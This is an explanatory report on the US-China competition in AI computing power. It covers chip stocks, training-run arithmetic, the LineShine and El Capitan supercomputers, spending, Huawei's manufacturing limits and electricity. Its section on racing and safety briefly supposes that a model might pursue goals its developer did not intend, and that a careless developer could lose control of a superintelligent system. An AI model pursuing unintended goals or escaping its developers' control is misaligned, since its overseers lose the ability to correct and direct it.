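# The race between the United States and China in supercomputing and AI computing power, and what it does to safety

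## What is the race over computing power, and how could it affect safety?

The United States and China are competing to build computing power for artificial intelligence. Computing power, or compute, means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. It can also mean the number of arithmetic operations the machines perform. Private companies do most of the building in both countries. Both governments encourage and regulate it, and the US government also tries to keep the best chips out of China.

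Talent and data also matter to AI, but governments have focused on compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives three reasons. A country can buy chips faster than it can educate researchers. Chips are physical objects, so a government can find out where they are and who owns them, which is much harder with data. And only a few companies can make the best chips, so a rule that binds those companies affects nearly everyone.

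### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Each answer takes billions or trillions of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time because they don't depend on one another's results. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or one of Huawei's Ascend series, handles thousands of simple operations at once, whereas an ordinary processor, or CPU, handles a few streams of varied instructions.

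AI chips also gain speed by using less precise numbers, which AI models can work with. Designers have cut the length of each number from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed. They have already achieved most of the speedup available this way, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI.

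Chips become outdated quickly. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost six times as much at launch as the company's leading chip of 2016, but it did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI found that developers typically stop using a leading chip to train the most advanced models about four years after its release. A country that lost access to new chips would therefore fall behind even if every chip it owned kept working.

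### Training, inference and the size of a run

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. During training, the model makes a prediction about a piece of data, and software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Running a trained model, called inference, takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because it adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about four operations. But inference continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model.

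The size of a training run follows from the hardware:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

A training run on 100,000 H100 chips lasting ten million seconds, or about 116 days, would perform about 4 × 10^26 operations. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for one another. Large runs typically reach 30–50% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, so this calculation assumes 40% (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 10^7 = 4 × 10^26). That is enough to train a model of one trillion parameters on about 67 trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter for each token. It is close to the largest training run on public record, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers now publish little about their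 newest models, so larger runs have probably happened.

By the same formula, a developer with 25,000 of the same chips would need fifteen months for that run. Few would attempt it, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. The developer with fewer chips therefore has to get more chips, get better ones, or find a method that needs fewer operations.

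Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. According to an Epoch AI analysis summarised in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, about 40% of that growth comes from using more chips, 33% from longer training runs and 27% from faster chips. On Epoch AI's trend, runs reach the nine-month limit around 2027. After that, growth has to come from more chips or better ones. American export controls restrict both by requiring a government licence to sell listed chips, tools or services to a foreign buyer.

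Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is misleading, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. They divide each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that the unit is an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications on paper. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter greatly for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, on a newer index that includes these factors, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

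### Why more compute has meant better models

The best evidence on how much compute matters comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, to their training compute, allowing for release date and developer. With ten times the compute, a model scoring 50% would score about 69%. Among the top models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Over the period, methods that spread across the whole field improved performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have.

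The study's estimate that the top models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, looks too high. Llama 2 70B took roughly 8 × 10^23 operations, and 5,000 times that would be about eight times the Grok 4 run. A 600-fold rise would fit the public record better. That would lower compute's share somewhat, but 600 is still far more than 7.5.

Below the frontier, however, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold over the same period. A developer short of chips can therefore reach last year's standard with much less compute, but still lack enough to advance the frontier.

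The study counts only the computation used in the training run. Developers also use compute for experiments, which are smaller runs that test an idea before the developer commits a hundred thousand chips to it. Better methods come largely from these experiments, so some of the efficiency that the study attributes to methods comes from compute. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, an advantage in compute can compound, because a developer whose data centre opens sooner trains a stronger model, which brings in revenue and helps its researchers build the next one.

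### Who takes part

Five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The American frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current capability, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the former xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). In China, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei run the large clouds, and the best-known developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Huawei designs the leading Chinese chips. American controls restricted its access to TSMC, so it relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which works with older equipment.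 The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Chinese government has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report. Chinese companies can also get around a ban on imports by renting computing power in data centres abroad, which is known as remote access.

### Three different contests

News reports often don't distinguish between a country having the fastest scientific supercomputer, the largest stock of AI chips and the most capable AI model.

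The TOP500, published twice a year, ranks scientific supercomputers by how fast they solve a huge system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, the precise kind that physicists and engineers need. China's LineShine took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflop/s (billion billion operations per second), ahead of the American El Capitan with 1.809, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine kept first place in November. It contains no AI chips. Most cloud companies do not enter their AI machines in the ranking, as The Standard's *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) points out.

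There is no official ranking of countries by their stock of AI chips, so analysts estimate the totals from sales, customs records and company reports. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But each country's stock is spread over many owners and uses. The five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest went to other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

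Developers use AI chips to build capable models, and they and outside testers measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The gap between the United States and China is narrower in model capability than in chips. Epoch AI considers the leading Chinese developers globally competitive despite their smaller resources. China can thus hold first place among scientific supercomputers and produce models not far behind the best, even with a small share of the world's AI chips.

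The gap between models can be measured in time, either as a lead or as a catch-up time. The lead is the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. If a Chinese developer matches in September what an American one could first do in January, the American lead is eight months. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stopped advancing. A follower with few chips may need much longer than eight months. It may also need less because of diffusion, the spread of methods and capabilities from leader to follower through published papers, open models, copying of outputs, staff moves or theft.

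### The worry about racing, and the worry about holding back

Safety precautions are the testing, monitoring, security and delay that make harm from an AI model less likely but take its developer time or money. People might use a model to break into computer systems, or a model might pursue something its developer did not intend. The simplest worry about racing is that developers in a close race lack time for precautions. Suppose a developer has a three-month lead and wants to spend two months testing a model before release. If its rival skips such tests, the developer still comes out a month ahead. With a one-month lead, the same tests would put it a month behind, so it has a reason to cut them short. The rival can reason the same way, so both may take less care than either would like. Game theorists have modeled this choice formally.

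The opposing worry is that if one side slows down and the other does not, the careful side loses its lead, and the less careful side decides how the most powerful systems get built and used. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that if democracies build more slowly while China speeds up, economic and military power will shift along with AI capability. They also argue that a race led by authoritarian governments carries a higher risk of catastrophe, because such governments tend to suppress dissent and hide failures, as the Soviet Union did before Chernobyl. An official in Beijing who distrusts Washington can make much the same case for a Chinese lead.

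The stakes look higher still to people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.) They have more reason to fear coming second if they think the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage, and more reason to fear haste if they think a careless developer could lose control of it.

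Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree with the other camp that a tighter race puts more pressure on democracies to cut corners, and they want a wider democratic lead because it would relieve that pressure. Their remedy works only if the leader uses its extra time for precautions instead of going faster, and if the follower does not respond by speeding up. The other remedy is for both countries to slow down together. This would avoid handing the lead to either, but each would need to verify that the other was keeping its word. The main reason to think such verification might be possible is the physical bulk of AI computing, which involves hundreds of thousands of chips and about as much power as a city uses.

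## Does having the fastest supercomputer put a country ahead in AI?

Having the fastest supercomputer puts a country only slightly ahead in AI. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the TOP500 list, has about as much computing power for AI as 8,000 to 20,000 H100s, depending on how one counts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The TOP500 ranks machines on a kind of arithmetic that many scientists need but that is mostly unnecessary for AI development. LineShine is much better evidence of what Chinese engineers can design without American parts than of China's position in AI. The US government has withheld such parts from a growing number of Chinese supercomputing centres since 2015.

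### From American chips to Chinese ones

A Chinese machine first led the TOP500 in November 2010. Tianhe-1A, designed by the National University of Defense Technology, ran at 2.57 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s). It used American chips, which TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2010* lists as 14,336 Intel processors and 7,168 Nvidia graphics chips. The university's next machine, Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, also used Intel chips and held first place on six lists in a row, from 2013 to 2015.

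The Chinese government planned to raise Tianhe-2 from about 33 petaflop/s to more than 110 with new Intel processors, according to Silicon UK's *US Bans Intel From Chinese Supercomputer Upgrades*. In February 2015 the US Department of Commerce stopped the sale. It put the university and three national supercomputing centres on its Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* reported that American officials feared China was using both Tianhe machines in nuclear tests.

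In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, replaced Tianhe-2 as the world's fastest supercomputer, at 93 petaflop/s. Instead of Intel chips, it used processors that were all designed and made in China (TOP500, 2016). Work on it must have started before the American ban that people sometimes credit for this change. TaihuLight appeared only sixteen months after the ban, and developing a new processor and building a machine around it takes longer than that.

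In 2019 the US government also added the supercomputer maker Sugon, three related companies and a computing institute in Wuxi to its Entity List, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved With Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*. It added seven more organisations in April 2021, including the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) set a "presumption of denial" for these seven, which means officials refuse export licences by default.

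China's national laboratories meanwhile stopped submitting results. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that by November 2025 China had several machines of about exascale speed and had entered none of them. The Next Platform (2025) pointed out that laboratories that boycott the list may still run the test when they commission a machine and not publish the score. A likely reason is that published results would help American officials decide which centres and suppliers to restrict next.

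The TOP500 list understated China's position for years and probably still does. The November 2026 edition includes 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It omits at least two other Chinese exascale machines, Sunway OceanLight and CNIS, as Cozma noted in *TOP500 at ISC'26* (2026).

### LineShine against El Capitan

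LineShine, which belongs to the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, reaches 2.198 exaflop/s, about a fifth more than El Capitan's 1.809. El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and is used by the agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal.

El Capitan, like most of the fastest machines, gets most of its speed from graphics chips. LineShine has no graphics chips and runs on about 45,000 LX2 processors, a Chinese design with 304 cores each. Every core contains a small unit for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), the main work in AI models and in many simulations. In most large machines, a separate graphics chip does this, so data has to move between it and the main processor. LineShine's designers wanted to avoid moving that data, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*.

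El Capitan still has the higher theoretical peak, at 2.821 exaflop/s against 2.736 for LineShine, according to the June table from TOP500 (2026). But LineShine reached 80% of its peak in the test and El Capitan only 64%. Processors fall short of their peak largely because they wait for data, so LineShine's network, memory and software contributed a lot to its win. LineShine also came first on HPCG, a test that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, with 22.00 petaflop/s to El Capitan's 17.41. Cozma takes this as a sign that LineShine, unlike earlier Chinese machines that led the list, is not just tuned for one benchmark.

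LineShine was faster than El Capitan but used about 17% more energy for each operation. It drew 42.2 megawatts during the test, while El Capitan drew 29.7.

### Why AI needs different arithmetic

The TOP500 test, High Performance Linpack, has a computer solve a system of n linear equations, which takes about ⅔n³ operations. Dongarra (2026) reports in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* that LineShine solved a system of 37.6 million equations. That takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or four and a half hours at 2.198 exaflop/s.

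The rules require 64-bit arithmetic throughout, which keeps about sixteen significant digits of each number. Simulations often need this precision because they advance in small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so rounding errors can build up. One simulation of turbulent air ran for 1.5 million steps on LineShine. Its programmers stored numbers in 32 bits to save time but did the critical calculations in 64 bits.

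An AI model can use much less precise numbers. Its parameters are estimates from messy data, and training keeps adjusting them, so an error in the fourth digit rarely matters. A 16-bit number is precise to only about three digits. The circuits that multiply such short numbers are much smaller, so many more fit on a chip.

The LX2 and the H100 show how far the two kinds of design have diverged. They are nearly level in 64-bit arithmetic, at 60 and 67 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second), but in 16-bit arithmetic the LX2 reaches 241 teraflop/s and the H100 nearly 1,000. Both draw about 700 watts. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) note in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, are slower than their predecessors at 64-bit work. A laboratory that replaced its H100s with the same number of Blackwell chips would have much more computing power for AI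 but could fall in the TOP500 ranking.

Dongarra and Luszczek's benchmark, HPL-MxP, comes closer to measuring what AI needs. The machine first solves the equations roughly, using numbers as short as 16 bits, and then refines the answer until it is as accurate as Linpack's. On a large system the rough stage takes nearly all the time, so the score mostly reflects low-precision speed. In June 2026 El Capitan led this ranking with 16.7 exaflop/s. The American machines Aurora and Frontier followed at 11.6 and 11.4, and LineShine came fourth at 7.92.

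### How many H100s is LineShine worth?

An H100 has a peak speed of about 1 petaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so LineShine's 7.92 exaflop/s equals roughly 8,000 H100s, about 0.5% of OpenAI's stock. This somewhat understates LineShine's relative speed, because it compares a measured speed with a peak that no H100 reaches in practice. Comparing peak speeds, using the figures in Dongarra's report, gives a higher number. The number is higher still in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI uses to calculate H100-equivalents.

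| Basis of comparison | LineShine | One H100 | LineShine in H100s | Fraction of OpenAI's 1.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-precision result against 16-bit peak | 7.92 exaflop/s | 1 petaflop/s | 8,000 | 1/215 |
| 16-bit peak against 16-bit peak | 11 exaflop/s | 1 petaflop/s | 11,000 | 1/155 |
| 8-bit peak against 8-bit peak | 40 exaflop/s | 2 petaflop/s | 20,000 | 1/85 |

Even the mixed-precision score is only a rough guide to AI work. *HPL MxP*, a technical note on the benchmark, explains that the score divides Linpack's standard count of operations by the time taken, whatever operations the machine performed. Solving equations is also a more regular computation than training a model, so a machine that does well at one can do badly at the other.

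LineShine seems to lose a lot of speed in real training. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* reports an AI training speed of 1.54 exaflop/s using about nine-tenths of the machine. About 3,900 H100s running at 40% of their peak, a typical rate for large runs, would match that. Better software may narrow the gap. But at that speed, LineShine would need more than eight years for a training run of 4 × 10^26 operations, which is close to the largest on public record. Even at the speed of its mixed-precision result, the run would take nineteen months, about twice Epoch AI's nine-month limit.

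Microsoft's Eagle, six places below LineShine on the list, is only a quarter as fast on Linpack but has a higher 16-bit peak. Its listed core count corresponds to 14,400 H100s, which gives a peak of about 14 exaflop/s, compared with LineShine's 11. Eagle is small by current standards. xAI's Colossus 2, which is not on the list, has over 550,000 Blackwell chips, according to Cozma. Each is equivalent to a little over two H100s, so together they have more than a hundred times LineShine's 16-bit peak.

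LineShine does help with AI in science, where the models are smaller. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes how a team used LineShine and CNIS to train models that predict the forces between atoms. Dongarra reports that another team combined AI with physical simulation to screen ten trillion possible drug compounds in under 23 hours. China could gain a good deal from work like this without getting any closer to matching the best language models.

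### What the two governments spend

Public supercomputers cost far less than AI companies' data centres. El Capitan cost about $600 million, and Sunway TaihuLight cost 1.8 billion yuan, or about $270 million at the time. Dongarra's report gives no price for LineShine, and the cost of the Chinese exascale machines that never entered the list is even harder to estimate, so comparing the two governments' total spending would be guesswork.

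The US Department of Energy, which owns El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, has started to buy machines for AI as well. In October 2025 it announced two for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox would have 10,000 Blackwell chips and Solstice would have 100,000. The department also announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD, funded with public and private money, to build Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Solstice would have the computing power of over 200,000 H100s, which is about twenty times LineShine's 16-bit peak but only about an eighth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

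James goes too far in concluding, in *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign*, that China won on a benchmark that Western laboratories no longer chase with their fastest machines. Weapons designers and climate scientists still need 64-bit arithmetic, and Cozma had expected the next number one to be Discovery or a new Japanese machine. Cozma also wonders whether LineShine will persuade Washington to spend more on the Energy Department's supercomputers. If it does, a ranking that is a poor measure of AI strength will still have added to the race. Beijing also has reasons to keep the contest going. People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) presented the November result as proof of the "leading edge of Chinese supercomputing".

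### What China built under sanctions

American restrictions did not stop China from building a first-rate scientific supercomputer. The Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List for about two years when work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023, so its engineers could not count on American processors or networking. The machine they built beats El Capitan at the kind of work El Capitan was built for. Its network, operating system and processor design are Chinese, although the processor uses the instruction set of Arm, a British company.

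It is much less clear who manufactured the processors. Harold writes in *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* that all the chips are domestic, but Dongarra found no statement of the manufacturer or the production process. Even the designer's identity is officially secret. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the TOP500 list* traces the common claim that Huawei designed the LX2 to an analysis by Jon Peddie Research, the firm that published Harold's article. The claim is plausible because the team that trained the atomic models on LineShine used Huawei's mathematical software, but this is only weak evidence that Huawei designed the chip and doesn't show who manufactured it.

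The number of processors is also small. A factory that can make 45,000 good processors over a year or two may still fall far short of the millions of chips that AI companies want. Matching the 16-bit computing power of OpenAI's chips would take about seven million LX2s, which would draw nearly five gigawatts, not counting cooling. Chinese AI developers rely instead on Huawei's Ascend chips and whatever Nvidia chips they can buy or rent.

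## How much AI computing power does each country have and buy?

By most counts the United States has six to ten times as much AI computing power as China. Estimates of China's share of the world's stock range from 5% to 15%, mainly because some analysts count the chips Chinese companies own, others the chips in China, and others the chips Chinese developers use. American companies are also buying chips much faster, so the gap is growing. The best Chinese models are still only about six to nine months behind the best American ones.

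### Why China's share can be 5%, 10% or 14%

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25%. The Chinese figure covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought legally. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

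China's share is larger when computing power is counted by location, at about 10% against 72% for the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* bases these shares on customs records and Chinese production data. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that 15% was in China and about three quarters in the United States, but it used a list of known data centres that covered only 10–20% of world capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries on the list as a lower bound, because China discloses so little. China's true share could still have been below 15%, since the list missed most American machines too.

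ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates each source of Chinese computing power separately in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, so readers can see where the published shares come from. It assumes a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Chips counted | H100-equivalents | Running total | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2% |
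| Huawei's chips | 700,000 | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese makers' chips | 200,000 | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first two rows cover the chips that Epoch AI counted as Chinese-owned, and their total is close to its figure of 5%, partly because ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch AI. Adding the smaller makers and the smuggled chips gives about 9% for everything inside China, close to the customs-based 10%. Rented chips bring the total to 14%. Many of the rented chips are in Southeast Asia, where the largest known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle and ByteDance developed together. Chips there can belong to an American company and be used by a Chinese one.

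The last row is also the least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk gives 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total. A colleague, Nick Corvino, separately estimated how many chips China's models would need for training and for serving users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems wrong, as one reader commented, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the distance to Beijing hardly matters. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

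The size of the American lead depends on whether computing power is counted by ownership, location or use. The five largest American companies own about thirteen times as much as all Chinese companies together, according to Epoch AI. About seven times as much is located in the United States as in China. At the end of 2025, Americans used at most six times as much as Chinese developers, a limit that assumes Americans used every chip Chinese developers did not. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projects that the ratio in use will be about eight to one at the end of 2026, which would be consistent with a growing gap.

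### The Chinese official figures

A Chinese state institute has ranked China ahead of the United States in "intelligent computing", China's official term for computing capacity suited to AI. This is hard to believe given China's own totals. The reader who commented on ChinaTalk also cited a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflop/s at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to the 1.82 million in the table and less than a third of what Google owns.

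The number of H100s the total equals depends on the arithmetic precision, which the total alone doesn't specify. In 8-bit arithmetic, it would equal only 800,000 H100s. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, where an H100 performs about 0.067 petaflop/s, it would equal 24 million, more than the world stock. Nobody has found anything like that many chips in China, so 16-bit is the sensible reading. On that reading, a ranking that puts China first must leave out most American capacity. Leaving out only the chips Google designs for itself would not put China first, since they account for about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents.

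The H100-equivalent ignores memory, so it understates China's computing power. After October 2023, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy was the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 but a lot of fast memory. They bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running models (inference). If each H20 counted as one H100, the stock inside China would rise from 1.8 million to 3.1 million H100-equivalents. China therefore lags less in its capacity to run models than in its capacity to train them.

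### What the leading developers use

For the race between models, the chips that each developer can use matter more than national totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
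| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI alone used almost as much computing power as all the chips in China could supply. Its computing power had grown seventeenfold in two years. The Institute for Progress projects that by the end of 2026 the five largest American developers will have about ten times as much computing power as the five largest Chinese ones.

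Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives a similar national ratio of nine to one, but says a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. If the Institute for Progress is right, the average American developer in the top five has ten times as much as the average Chinese one. Both figures could be correct if Parrack's counterpart is a Chinese company with far more chips than the average, as ByteDance may be.

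### What each side spends

Last year's stock of AI computing power is a poor guide to next year's, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia alone should ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. Companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion, an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese spenders, plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026.

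Figures for Chinese companies as a group are less reliable. The Pinsker Centre's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that capital spending by Chinese cloud companies would rise 65% in 2025, with $70 billion going into AI development. The $70 billion is roughly a tenth of the American figure for 2026. Chinese companies also have less income to reinvest. According to Epoch AI, the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

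The Chinese state makes up part of the difference. It subsidises electricity for data centres and is building a national network of linked computing hubs, which ThePrint describes as part of "generous state support". One planned project, a 760-acre "data island" in Wuhu, would cost $37 billion. Private investment in AI is much larger in the United States, where it reached $285.9 billion in 2025, MeriTalk (2026) reports from Stanford University's AI Index. The anonymous website *US vs China* puts that at 23 times the Chinese figure, but notes that the ratio leaves out about $184 billion that Chinese government funds have invested since 2000 and a $138 billion state venture fund announced in 2025. These funds spread their spending over many years, though, and American companies are spending more than both sums combined on computing clusters in 2026 alone.

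Construction plans also show a US lead. As of 2025, Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was planned to reach a capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts in 2027. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and should reach about 350 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The Huawei site cost $6.4 billion and has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 7% of what SpaceX has at Colossus 2.

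More money would not quickly solve China's shortage of AI computing power, because Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips. China's supply depends heavily on how many chips Huawei can make.

### Huawei's output and what limits it

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers have supplied. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will ship 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supply less than 4% as much computing power, though the share could reach 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

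Part of the weakness comes from manufacturing. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. To catch up, SMIC would need the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with light, but American export controls keep them out of China. Huawei could make its chips bigger instead, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. For the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon that do the computing from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably to get more working ones from each wafer.

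Memory is the tighter limit. An AI chip needs data as fast as it can process it, so designers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, right beside the processor. Huawei used to rely on Korean HBM, some of it stockpiled and some smuggled. Chinese makers have only begun to produce their own. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei gets by:

- About 750,000 chips use slower, ordinary memory. Huawei designed this version for reading a user's prompt, the part of inference that depends least on memory speed.
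- About 430,000 are an older model with Korean HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers.
- About 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- About 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The gap is this large because by 2028 Nvidia should have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even smuggled HBM equal to ten times China's entire 2028 supply would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

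SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about Huawei's manufacturing. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. Both estimates can be right, since a processor is of little use without memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, which opposes selling China better Nvidia chips, is more pessimistic about Huawei than Epoch AI. It argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

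Huawei does better on some other measures. At Epoch AI's guessed price of $20,000, the HBM version of the Ascend 950 would offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, though less than a third of the arithmetic. Huawei also links 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. But its software is much less mature, so its chips probably fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do.

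### Electricity

China consumes about twice as much electricity as the United States, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*, and could direct more of it to AI. But American data centres of all kinds used 184–231 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with about 140 for Chinese ones.

China currently has far more electricity than its AI chips can use. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, all 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China would draw about 3.8 gigawatts. If they ran all year, they would use 33 terawatt-hours, less than a quarter of what Chinese data centres used in 2024. Cheap power helps Huawei's customers tolerate inefficient chips. OpenAI's computing fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly half as much as Horinger.

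The United States has more trouble finding power than chips. At OpenAI's rate, the chips that Nvidia ships in 2026 would need about 25 gigawatts, or some 220 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as all American data centres used in 2024. The true American figure will be lower, because Nvidia's newest chips are more efficient and some will go to other countries, but most of Nvidia's past output has gone to the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain American projects, although these still move faster than projects in most countries. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for less red tape and more power for data centres. American companies can also build in the Gulf states, which are offering energy and capital. The companies would still own the chips, but the share of computing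 power located in the United States would fall.

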